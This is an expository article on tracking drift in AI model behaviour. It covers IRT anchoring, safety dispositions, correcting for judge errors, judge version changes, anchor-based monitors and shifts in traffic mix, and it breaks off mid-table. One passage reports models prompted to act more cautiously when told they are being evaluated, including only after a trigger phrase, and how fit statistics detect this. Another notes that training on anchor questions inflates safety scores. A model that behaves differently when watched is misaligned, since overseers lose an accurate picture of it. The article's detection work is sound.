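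*Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method for AI models that needs no conversion step. Earlier IRT-based evaluations re-estimated every parameter whenever someone added a dataset, which moved the scale, so old and new abilities could not be compared. The new method locks the parameters of questions already in the bank. In the example above, the three anchors would stay at −1, 0 and 1. The reference models' answers to the anchors place those models on the old scale, and their abilities on that scale are then used to estimate the difficulties of the new questions. Psychometricians call this fixed-parameter calibration.

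The method was tested on about 400 models, with six datasets added one at a time and, in a second experiment, 57 subjects from MMLU. With 100 anchor questions per dataset, it predicted a model's full score within 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error did not build up as the question bank grew. Anchors spread over the whole range of difficulty and discrimination worked much better than the most discriminating questions, which bunch together.

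The method's advantage over drawing 100 questions at random was small, however. Its rankings correlated with the full benchmark's at .94 on the six datasets, compared with .91 for random drawing, and both reached .98 on MMLU. An average error of 2 to 3 points would also hide many of the changes a drift test is meant to detect. Because the researchers added existing datasets in random order, no questions aged or leaked between steps of the experiment. Locked parameters are vulnerable to leaks because a memorized anchor keeps its old difficulty, so every model that has memorized it appears more able.

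The number of reference models needed is another obstacle. On the six datasets, Habba and colleagues got reliable results only with roughly 100 or more. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that standard IRT software assumes many test takers and few questions, while AI benchmarks have the reverse. Asking one model the same question many times reduces the noise in its answers but, as Takayama and Shimizu (2026) explain in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, does not add another test taker. A month of Cursor's snapshots would probably add little either, because they are so alike.

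Questions selected using many different models can also work poorly for comparing successive snapshots of one model. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) followed ten models through their initial training and found that scores based on 100 questions chosen with IRT rose less smoothly than ordinary scores. Newer methods may do better, but this is the closest published test of IRT on a continually changing model.

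### Linking two versions of METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks they can complete. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times human experts on each task, runs each model about eight times and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This resembles the Rasch model with difficulty set by human completion time, so one might expect results from different sets of tasks to be comparable without anchors, because difficulty is in the same unit in every set.

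In January 2026 METR replaced version 1.0 with version 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR (2026) attributes the changes in models' horizons mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and a small share to new software.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the two versions on the seven systems that had results from both. He fitted a line to the base-2 logarithms of the horizons, so that one unit is a doubling, and found a slope of 1.206. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor. If one system's horizon was eight times another's on version 1.0 (three doublings), the line predicts a ratio of about 12 on version 1.1 (3.6 doublings). A trend that doubled every six months on the old scale would double about every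 five months on the new one.

Costa ran the same check on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, after converting both scores to logits.

| Link | Systems in both | Slope (95% interval) | Power to detect a departure of the size found | Systems needed to detect a slope 10% away from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR 1.0 to 1.1 | 7 | 1.206 (1.021–1.390) | 63% | 31 |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | 6 | 0.976 (0.793–1.159) | 6% | 23 |

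With so few systems, neither link could reliably detect a slope less than about 25% away from 1. The METR slope is statistically different from 1, but its interval runs from almost no stretching to a great deal. Whether the MMLU scores appear to have only shifted or to have stretched also depends on the choice of scale. For the same six systems, the slope is 0.976 in logits, 1.312 in plain percentages and 1.984 in logarithms. Costa adds that MMLU-Pro demands more reasoning and offers different answer options, which makes it more a different test than a new version of MMLU.

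His figures for how many systems are needed assume the same noise and spread of scores. Systems chosen to cover the whole range of the old scale would link the tests better than seven that happened to take both. A developer planning to change its questions could choose these systems in advance, while it can still run the old models.

### From abilities to dispositions

IRT can describe behavior if safe replies count as correct answers. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), a difficult question is one that draws unsafe replies even from relatively safe models. The two-parameter model suits safety questions better than the Rasch model because some questions separate safe models from unsafe ones much more sharply than others.

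Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted this model to the replies of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. A single scale explained only 47% of the differences among the models' abilities. Three scales, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that did well on two of the benchmarks of harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −.67 and −.77. Each scale needs its own anchors and link, because linking two versions of a combined safety score would give a result that depends on how many questions of each kind each version contains.

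Benchmark names are a poor guide to which questions belong together. Do-Not-Answer, a collection of harmful requests, fell on the truthfulness scale rather than with the other refusal tests. Estimating several scales at once, question by question, does not reliably solve this on small benchmarks. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fitted two-dimensional models to 13 of them and checked whether repeated runs of the estimation agreed, using a statistic called $\hat R$ that is close to 1 when they do. The worst $\hat R$ was 1.54 or higher in 12 of the 13 fits, while Jewsbury and colleagues discard an anchor if its $\hat R$ exceeds 1.05.

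The two-parameter model also assumes, as *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains, that a model with a higher ability has a better chance on every question. This need not hold for dispositions. An update can make an assistant stricter about weapons and laxer about fraud while leaving its position on the refusal scale unchanged. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that they could not tell apart on any of the eight benchmarks with a 40-question test. The models in these pairs still behaved differently on a median of 1,052 questions, about a fifth of the total. Of the 41 pairs, 24 were snapshots or size variants from the same company.

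They also changed models' behavior deliberately, using a system prompt that announced an evaluation and told the model to be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every question, the estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69 logits, enough to increase the chance of a safe reply from 50% to 84%, and comparing it with the model's earlier ability caught 84% of the cases. When the instruction applied only to one category of harm or after a trigger phrase, the ability moved by 0.24 to 0.35 logits, which is easy to miss. Another statistic, person fit, flags a model whose pattern of answers is improbable for its ability, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, it caught 80% to 100% of these selective cases under each wording of the prompt. A drift report could therefore include the change in ability, the person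 fit and the questions with the largest shifts.

Estimates for individual questions are less reliable than those for models. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and calibrated each half separately, the 25 HarmBench questions that discriminated most in one half kept only 38% of their discrimination in the other. Adding statistical assumptions that discourage extreme values raised this to 76%. A tester who picks anchors for their high discrimination in a small group of models will therefore pick some whose estimates are high partly by chance.

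Many dispositions come in degrees, and a judge may rate flattery from 1 to 5 instead of yes or no. The graded response model, an extension of IRT, gives each question a threshold for every step of the scale:

$$P(\text{rating} \ge k) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b_k)\big)$$

With a discrimination of 1 and thresholds of −2, −1, 0.5 and 2, a model with a flattery level of 0.5 is rated at least 2 in 92% of replies, at least 3 in 82%, at least 4 in 50%, and 5 in 18%. Adding these chances to 1 gives an average rating of 3.4. The linking formulas still work, since $A$ and $B$ convert the thresholds just as they convert difficulties. But the thresholds depend on the judge as well as the question. A stricter judge would move all of them, so the judge needs anchors too. Changing the format of the answers can have a similar effect. Takayama and Shimizu put probability scores from one leaderboard and right-or-wrong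 scores from another on the same scale, and found systematic shifts in ability between the two protocols.

Training on anchors is also harder to notice when they measure a disposition rather than a capability. A model that has memorized the answer to a very hard math question stands out because it fails other questions of the same difficulty. A refusal looks the same whether the model learned to refuse that one request or all requests like it. One way to check is to pair each anchor with a new question that is equally difficult for the frozen models. If a new snapshot refuses 95% of the anchors but only 80% of their partners, the developer has probably trained on the anchors, or on something close to them.

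*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a system in which a panel of reference models defines a difficulty scale for each category of harmful request, and newly generated requests can be added to that scale. The method assumes that the panel's abilities cover the range of the models under test, so the scale would have little support for a much stricter or laxer new model.

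The desired answer to a question can also change while its wording stays the same. Suppose that in March an anchor asks for the dose of a prescription medicine, and the developer's rules tell the assistant to send the user to a doctor. By June, pharmacies sell the medicine over the counter, and the rules tell the assistant to give the dose. If the new snapshot does so, its answer will differ from those of the frozen models, and a test for differential item functioning may flag the anchor. If the new snapshot still sends the user to a doctor, it behaves as the old one did and no statistic will flag the anchor, although the assistant is now refusing a harmless request. Someone therefore has to reread the anchors from time to time and check whether the desired answers have changed.

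## When the AI judge changes too

Rereading the anchors keeps the questions current, but the scores also depend on the judge, which gets updated too. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice in 2% of its replies, both before and after an update. The old judge catches 90% of the dangerous replies (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones (its false-positive rate). The new judge catches 95% and wrongly flags 5%.

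| | Dangerous replies flagged | Safe replies flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 2% × .90 = 1.8% | 98% × .02 = 2.0% | 3.8% |
| New judge | 2% × .95 = 1.9% | 98% × .05 = 4.9% | 6.8% |

The reported rate nearly doubles even though the assistant has not changed. The judge's better sensitivity adds 0.1 points, and its extra false positives add 2.9.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

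If $\theta$ is the true rate, $s$ the judge's sensitivity and $f$ its false-positive rate, the reported rate $p$ is

$$p = s\theta + f(1-\theta) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \theta = \frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

Correcting the old judge's 3.76% gives (.0376 − .02)/.88 = 2%, and correcting the new judge's 6.8% gives (.068 − .05)/.90 = 2%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges.

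Dividing $p$ by $\theta$ shows why false positives matter most for rare behaviors:

$$\frac{p}{\theta} = s + f\,\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}$$

Low sensitivity lowers the reported rate by the same proportion however rare the behavior is, but false positives inflate it by a factor that grows without limit as the behavior gets rarer. The new judge would report 1.15 times the true rate when that rate is 20%, 3.4 times at 2%, and 26 times at 0.2%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds the same pattern, and warns that the correction is inaccurate if the judge makes more mistakes on some kinds of content than on others.

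A tester has to estimate $s$ and $f$ by comparing many of the judge's labels with human ones. Even if people check 500 safe replies and find a false-positive rate of 5%, the uncertainty in that rate alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 1.1 points, more than half of the 2% being measured. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to divide the human labels between positive and negative cases to narrow it. In the example, the best division is 49 safe replies for every dangerous one.

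A few errors in the calibration set can greatly change the corrected result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On the calibration pairs, it recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly labeled 3 of 94 other pairs as similar. If 2% of pairs were truly similar, this judge would report about 4.9%. If the calibration set had contained 1 false match instead of 3, the correction would give 4.4% instead of 2%. With 5 false matches, it would give a negative number, which the researchers would report as zero.

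The correction also fails when the judge misses most cases, because the denominator $s-f$ is then small. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this makes the estimate unstable. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer-transaction agents that recognized only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. It reported no defects in one set of conversations, and no formula can recover the true rate from that result.

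Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote helps less than one might expect, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), forecasts of the majority vote's accuracy were off by 8 to 9 percentage points when they treated the votes as independent, and by less than one point when they allowed for shared errors.

### When a judge's bias cancels

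A tester who only wants to know whether a behavior has changed may hope to skip the correction. If the same judge grades both snapshots and makes the same kinds of error on each, subtracting the reported rates gives

$$p_1 - p_0 = (s-f)(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

When the old judge scores both versions of the model, its false positives nearly cancel. If dangerous advice rises from 2% to 4% of replies, the rate the old judge reports rises from 3.8% to 5.5%, an increase of 1.8 points before rounding instead of 2. A weak judge would shrink the measured change much more, but could not reverse it unless it flagged safe replies more often than dangerous ones.

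Replacing the judge between the two measurements breaks this argument, as the opening example shows. A tester can avoid that by running one judge on saved replies from both snapshots. Keeping the judge's error rates the same for both snapshots is harder, because an update that changes the model's style can change them. Suppose the new snapshot gives dangerous advice in 4% of replies but adds careful disclaimers. The judge now catches only 60% of the dangerous replies and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, so it reports .04 × .60 + .96 × .01 = 3.4%. The reported rate has fallen from 3.8% even though the true rate has doubled.

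There is good evidence that judges react to style. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested for a bias toward long answers by adding generic padding. The measured bias was .547 for a very small Qwen model and about .13 for stronger MiniMax judges. A better judge would therefore reduce the problem but not remove it.

Judges also treat some models' writing differently from others'. *CyclicJudge* (2026) estimated how far each judge's scores differed from the average judge's. On one benchmark, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the small model Qwen 2.5 7B down by 1.04 and 1.14 points, but marked each other down by only 0.71 and 0.23. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), a GPT-4 judge favored models from its own provider. If the estimate is in the usual log-odds units, this bias is large enough to turn an even contest into roughly a 60–40 win. Collecting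 more comparisons does not remove such a bias.

These studies compare different models, and two snapshots of one model taken a few hours apart probably differ much less in style. So the argument that bias cancels is reasonable for a small update but poor for one meant to change how the model writes, such as the changes to communication style in Composer 2.5. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping one family of models for judging only. This prevents the judge from favoring its own family, but not from reacting to length or tone.

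The safest remedy is to have people label some replies from each snapshot. A method called prediction-powered inference combines these labels with the judge's much larger number of grades. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{human}} + (\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{labeled}})$$

If people find dangerous advice in 4.0% of the labeled replies, and the judge flags 3.6% of those replies and 3.4% of all replies, the estimate is 4.0 + (3.4 − 3.6) = 3.8%. Because the human labels come from the snapshot under test, testers don't have to assume that the judge's error rates are the same for every snapshot, as they would if they reused error rates measured on an older one.

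### Three judge replacements

The judge in the opening example has two error rates, but a judge that gives scores can change in more ways. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) examines what happens when a newer version of an open model replaces the older one as judge. It compares Qwen 3.5 with 3.6, Gemma 3 with 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 with 3.2, using stored copies of the weights so that the models couldn't change unnoticed.

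The judges scored 348 research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions whose ideas human reviewers had already rated for soundness. The texts stayed the same throughout. Of the proposals, 48 served as anchors (12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary) and the other 300 formed a pool. Zhang and Yang finalized their plans and analysis code before each stage, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterward.

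They describe a judge as a function:

$$s_v(x) = g_v\big(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v\big)$$

Here $z(x)$ holds the judge's impressions of a proposal on criteria such as evidence and novelty, $w_v$ is the weight on each criterion, $b_v$ is the judge's general leniency, and $g_v$ turns the total into a score. A new version of the judge can differ in any of these. The invented example below shows how each change affects the scores of four proposals.

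| Proposal | Old judge | Moved origin ($b$) | Changed order ($w$) | Lost resolution ($g$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

In the real replacements, Zhang and Yang measured the average shift in scores, in units of the scores' standard deviation (SD). They measured agreement on the order of proposals with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. They also ran each judge twice on the pool to see how well it agreed with itself.

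| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on the anchors | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.65 SD more lenient |
| Shift on the pool | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.11 SD stricter, could be zero | 0.45 SD more lenient |
| τ, old judge against new | .61 | .51 | .18 |
| τ, old judge against itself | .70 | .70 | .34 |
| τ, new judge against itself | .68 | .82 | .76 |

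The update to Qwen mostly shifted its scores by a constant amount, but the update to Gemma changed how it ranked the proposals. The new Gemma was 0.80 SD stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 SD more lenient on the highest third. A judge that only spread its scores more widely could produce the same pattern, so the low rank correlation (τ) between versions is better evidence that the order changed. Gemma 4 agreed with the human reviewers better than any of the other five judges, so the update did not make it worse, but even an improved judge can make old and new scores impossible to compare.

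After the update from Mistral 3.1 to 3.2, the judge gave 93% of the pool the same score, so it could no longer distinguish most proposals from one another. Of the proposals in the top 30%, 59% changed. That 59% overstates the update's effect, because rerunning Mistral 3.1 changed 38% of its own top group.

Zhang and Yang checked whether a software fault could explain the constant score. All 252 pool replies they examined were readable, and the written reasons were specific to each proposal. When they asked for a list of defects instead of a score, Mistral 3.2 told sound anchors from flawed ones better than its predecessor, so only the step of turning its assessment into a score had failed. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores, and the same model used its scale normally on a separate test of code review. A judge that works on one task may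 therefore be useless on another. Using only part of a scale is not unusual. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, note that one judge may use all five values of a five-point scale while another in effect uses three.

Zhang and Yang tested whether new versions grade differently because they know more about the subject. They gave both Qwen versions and both Gemma versions the same list of facts about each proposal. As a placebo, they gave the judges only general facts about the research area. The facts about the proposals narrowed the gap between versions by only 0.06 SD, which was within the noise, and the placebo narrowed it at least as much. Giving the judges a list of a proposal's defects seemed to help in an exploratory analysis, but this did not replicate on Mistral. The facts about the proposals covered only about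 5% of the problems that reviewers had found, so better information might still close the gap.

### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration fits a rule for converting one judge's scores into the other's. When only the origin has moved, as in the invented table, subtracting 1 from every new score recovers the old ones. When the order has changed, the new judge gives proposals A and D a 5 each, but the old judge gave them 3 and 6, and no rule can convert a 5 into both. When the resolution is lost, the new judge gives every proposal a 6, so no rule can recover the differences between the old scores.

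Recalibration worked less consistently on real data. On Qwen, rules fitted to 40 or more proposals from the pool typically removed 76% to 81% of the average gap, but a rule fitted to the original 24 anchors slightly widened it. On both Qwen and Gemma, even a rule fitted to the whole pool explained less than 8% of the gap's variation across proposals. Recalibration can therefore correct the average while leaving most individual scores wrong, so it is good enough for tracking an overall rate but not for deciding which replies are dangerous.

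Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls, in which both judges score a fixed set of anchors several times before the new one takes over. The set must include sound and flawed examples from the same kind of task. The tester asks three questions in order:

1. Has the new judge stopped discriminating? If more than half its scores are the same, or if it separates sound anchors from flawed ones by less than 0.30 SD, the tester should not use it.
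2. Has the order changed by more than noise? If the old and new judges agree with each other less than each agrees with itself, the tester should rescore the old replies with the new judge, or keep the old one.
3. Have more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions changed? If so, and the order is intact, the tester can recalibrate.

The thresholds came partly from the same data, so Zhang and Yang fixed them and tested them on two pairs of commercial models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 SD, and DeepSeek's more capable "pro" model was more lenient than its "flash" model by 0.42 SD. They concluded that the tester should recalibrate in both cases. On 220 more proposals, the shift between the GPT models was 0.73 SD, and 33% of accept-or-reject decisions changed. Recalibration reduced the share of changed decisions to 19%.

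These two tests used only the thresholds for the first and third questions. On the anchors, the GPT versions agreed with each other at τ = .85, less than each agreed with itself (.89 or .92). Under the rule for the second question, the tester should therefore have rescored the old replies. Rescoring would probably have been the better advice, since 19% of decisions still differed after recalibration.

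Rescoring is often easy when measuring drift, because it needs only the saved replies. A yes-or-no judge needs the same care. If it can no longer distinguish safe replies from dangerous ones, it flags both equally often, so the difference between the two rates, $s-f$, falls to zero and the reported rate stays the same however the model behaves.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed model

Auditing a new judge before it replaces the old one works only if someone knows about the replacement. Since providers often don't announce changes, Dietz and colleagues advise regularly repeating the comparison with human labels. The monitor in Yitao Li's *Who Drifted* makes that comparison continuously. It combines an alarm for the product with an alarm for the judge, and works in five steps.

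1. **Grade the product.** A cheap judge scores every reply from 0 to 1, and a stronger judge scores a random 30% to correct the cheap one. An e-process, the betting method described earlier, raises an alarm if quality on any topic and criterion falls more than 0.05 below its starting level.
2. **Set aside anchors.** Before monitoring starts, the tester collects 200 old replies with human scores and records the average gap between the strong judge's scores and the human ones.
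3. **Rescore the anchors.** After every fifth new reply, the current strong judge scores one anchor chosen at random. The anchors and their human scores never change, so if the average gap moves, the judge must have changed.
4. **Bet on the gap.** A separate group of e-processes bets that the gap has moved, up or down, on each criterion.
5. **Reach a verdict.** If neither alarm sounds, the verdict is "none." If the anchor alarm sounds before the product alarm, or within a set number of replies after it, the verdict is "judge." If the product alarm sounds and the anchors stay quiet for that long, the verdict is "system," meaning the product itself.

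For the fourth step, the monitor converts each gap to a number $g$ between 0 and 1 by adding 1 and halving. To bet that the judge has become harsher, the gambler multiplies the money by

$$e = 1 + \lambda\,(q_0 - g)$$

where $q_0$ is the average converted gap at the start and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the judge used to match the human scores on average, $q_0$ is .50. A judge that now scores an anchor .10 too low gives $g = .45$, so a bet of size 1 multiplies the money by 1.05. With five criteria and two directions there are ten such bets, and each must reach 100 units to keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 10%.

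The fifth step includes a waiting period, which Li calls the guard window, because a harsher judge also lowers the product's scores. The product alarm may sound first, so the tester needs to wait for the anchors before blaming the product. A longer window delays true product alarms, but it does not raise the risk of wrongly blaming the judge above the anchors' false-alarm rate.

Li tested the monitor on two public collections with human ratings, one of assistant replies and one of summaries. Each condition had 60 runs of 1,200 items, with a change after the 300th item in each run. In one test, the strong judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was more lenient by up to .07. In another, the model stayed the same but a stricter scoring prompt lowered most scores.

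| Result | Assistant replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| More lenient judge detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 |
| Typical delay in detecting it | 498 items | 555 items |
| Stricter judge blamed on the product, window of 50 items | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| Stricter judge blamed on the product, window of 300 items | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Real fall in product quality detected | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

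The monitor never attributed the effect of the more lenient judge to the product, but Li acknowledges that this was partly guaranteed, since higher scores cannot set off an alarm for falling quality. The stricter prompt was the harder test. The number of anchors also mattered. With 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 items, the monitor caught the lenient judge in only 4 of 60 runs on each collection. In a test with a larger artificial shift, that small budget led the monitor to attribute 48 of 60 judge changes in the assistant replies to the product.

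Li compared the anchor e-processes with what he describes as the usual industry practice, which is to run a z-test on the most recent anchor scores after each new score, at the 5% level. When nothing had changed, the z-test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs for assistant replies and 67% for summaries, while the e-processes did so in 3%. The 75% figure depends on the length of the stream and how often the tester looks, but the false alarms come from repeated testing without correction, as discussed earlier.

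*Who Drifted* is a single-author preprint, and its streams replay existing replies and scores with changes inserted at a known point. Nobody has yet published a test on a live product. The paper simulates a silent update by switching from Pro to Flash, which are two named models. The monitor also reports "judge" when both the judge and the product have deteriorated, so a tester who gets that verdict still has to check the product. Because the anchors pool all topics, a judge that changed only on medical questions would be harder to detect.

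A more basic problem is that the anchors are old replies. If a new snapshot writes in a style that the unchanged judge dislikes, its scores fall while the anchor scores stay the same, and the verdict is "system" even if the replies are as good as before. Only human labels on the new replies can show that the product changed without getting worse.

### The GPT-4o judge that went to zero

Without anchors, a tester may have to guess why a judge's results changed. Liu (2026) reports such a case in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*. An agent answered questions using one of eleven prompting strategies, such as "solve step by step," and GPT-4o judged each answer against a baseline. Each win made the agent more likely to use that strategy again, and each loss made it less likely.

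Liu wanted to know whether the habits an agent learned on text tasks carried over to visual ones. The measure, called coupling, compares the strategy weights $w_{T\to V}$ of an agent trained on text and then on visual tasks with the weights $w_V$ of one trained on visual tasks alone:

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert w_{T\to V} - w_V \rVert}{\lVert w_V \rVert}$$

In May 2026, coupling averaged 1.176 over eight runs, ranging from 0.74 to 1.74. In June, with the same protocol and the same dated model identifier, it was exactly 0 in all eight runs. Liu concludes that a silent update to GPT-4o is the only plausible explanation.

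An exact zero is an odd result for an update. The agent picks strategies at random, and every win or loss changes the weights, so two agents with different training should almost never end up with identical weights, whatever the judge prefers. The weights would match if they never changed from their starting values, for example because the judge's replies were empty or unreadable and the software skipped them. Zhang and Yang checked for this with Mistral, but Liu does not report doing so.

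Other results in the same paper fit a fault better than a change in the judge's preferences. With a Qwen judge, 25 of 30 runs gave exactly zero and the average was .187, so the other five must have averaged about 1.1, close to GPT-4o's result in May. With DeepSeek judging its own answers, 29 of 30 runs gave zero and the other must have been about 1.0. A judge whose preferences had weakened should produce many values in between. In a separate calibration test, GPT-4o scored zero on both strategy concentration and accuracy, and Liu excluded that result as a data artifact.

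The strongest evidence against a lasting update came on 27 June, when Liu reran the experiment on the same GPT-4o snapshot through a different intermediary service. Coupling was strong again, averaging 1.254 over five runs with the original settings and 1.007 over five with another learning rule, and no run gave zero coupling. If OpenAI had changed the model behind the identifier, it would have had to change it back within weeks. Liu calls this rerun a replication on the official API in one place but says elsewhere that no such replication was attempted.

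A fault somewhere between Liu's software and the model explains the exact zeros, the all-or-nothing runs and the recovery with fewer assumptions than a silent change of model does. A silent change remains possible, particularly at the first intermediary, which could have sent the requests to another model. Huang's panel found that hosted services do change while keeping the same name. The raw replies from the June runs would show whether the judge answered at all.

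## Separating a changed model from changed users

Rerunning saved questions with a saved judge keeps both constant. Developers also measure behavior in live conversations, where users choose the questions, so a rate can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose an assistant flatters the user in 1% of its replies about work and 5% of its other replies. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of consumer use in June 2024 to 73% a year later. With the 2024 mix, the assistant would flatter in 3.1% of replies (.47 × 1% + .53 × 5%). With the 2025 mix, it would flatter in 3.9%, even though its rate for each kind of message stayed the same.

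Williams and colleagues tracked the weekly rates of various kinds of misbehavior in OpenAI's logs while GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were in use. For the median behavior, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed from that model to the next. The change of model mattered more only for the behaviors whose rates moved most. OpenAI also edited system prompts during those months, so users did not cause all of the variation.

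### Splitting a change into mix and model

Suppose an assistant receives an update between March and June. Over the same period, people using it for work fall from 60% to 40% of traffic, and people seeking personal advice rise from 40% to 60%.

| | Share, March | Share, June | Flattery, March | Flattery, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 60% | 40% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Advice | 40% | 60% | 5% | 4.5% |
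| All traffic | 100% | 100% | 2.6% | 3.02% |

Flattery fell in both groups, but the total rose by 0.42 points. A developer who looked only at the total might withdraw an update that had improved the model.

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for this problem in 1955. If $w_g$ is a group's share of traffic and $r_g$ is its rate of flattery, with 0 for March and 1 for June, then

$$R_1 - R_0 = \underbrace{\sum_g (w_{1g}-w_{0g})\,\frac{r_{0g}+r_{1g}}{2}}_{\text{mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_g (r_{1g}-r_{0g})\,\frac{w_{0g}+w_{1g}}{2}}_{\text{model}}$$

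The mix term multiplies each group's change in share by its average rate. This gives −20 points × 0.9% = −0.18 points for work and +20 points × 4.75% = +0.95 points for advice, a total of +0.77 points. The model term multiplies each group's change in rate by its average share. This gives −0.2 points × 0.5 = −0.10 points for work and −0.5 points × 0.5 = −0.25 points for advice, a total of −0.35 points. The two terms add up to the observed change of +0.42 points.

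Using averages is one option. The model term is −0.32 with the March shares and −0.38 with the June shares. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses a version that reports the overlap as a separate interaction term, which would be −0.06 here. The update reduced flattery under all of these versions, but they could give results with different signs if, for example, the new snapshot had flattered work users in 5% of replies and advice seekers in 2%.

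| Reference | Mix | Model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March shares for the model term, June rates for the mix term | −0.6 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| June shares for the model term, March rates for the mix term | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Average of the two | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.6 |

The update made the model worse for March's users and slightly better for June's. Neither answer is wrong, and the average hides the disagreement.

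Such reversals occur in real data. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) examines the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a relative of Kitagawa's method that uses regression to handle many characteristics at once. The researchers compared death rates of men and women in 139 subsets of intensive-care records. With linear regression, switching the reference group reversed the sign of at least one term in 27 subsets, though only 2 of these reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level. With a large pretrained model instead of the regression, there were 76 reversals, 19 of them significant. They recommend reporting results with each group as the reference. A drift report should give each group's rates first, since they show which users got a better model and which got a worse one.

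### What the groups miss

The decomposition counts any change in a group's rate as a change in the model. Suppose half of the advice seekers ask about emails, where the assistant flatters 2% of the time, and half ask about relationships, where it flatters 8% of the time. The group's rate is 5%. If relationship questions grow to 60% of the group's questions, the rate rises to 5.6% without any model update, and the formula wrongly attributes the increase to the model.

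Usage studies suggest that much of the change in how people use a model happens within the obvious user groups. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of work messages fell mainly because existing groups of users changed their habits, not because different kinds of people joined. A tester who grouped users by signup date would have seen most of that change within groups. Broad categories of use can also hide change. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, reports that the split between work and other uses has been stable since mid-2024 in every country but Brazil. The share of personal conversations has still kept rising, which means that coursework's share has shrunk. A tester who sorted conversations only into work and non-work would miss that shift.

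The user population is also still changing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes growth across age groups and in more countries, with a rising share of use by people with typically feminine first names. These figures leave out Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and the enterprise and education products, so they understate use at work and in schools.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky found a way to do without fixed groups. Their *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) asks why a prediction model gets worse on new data, and separates a change in the inputs from a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. In the flattery example, the inputs are users' messages and the relation is the chance that a given message gets a flattering reply. That chance is comparable only for messages that occur in both periods, so the method defines a shared distribution,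 which gives most weight to inputs common in both:

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

The shared distribution weights each input $x$ in proportion to $pq/(p+q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the frequencies of $x$ before and after. The total change then splits into three steps, from the old inputs to the shared ones, from the old relation to the new one, and from the shared inputs to the new ones. The weight is .24 for both groups of users, so the shared distribution is half work and half advice.

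| Step | Calculation | Change |
|---|---|---|
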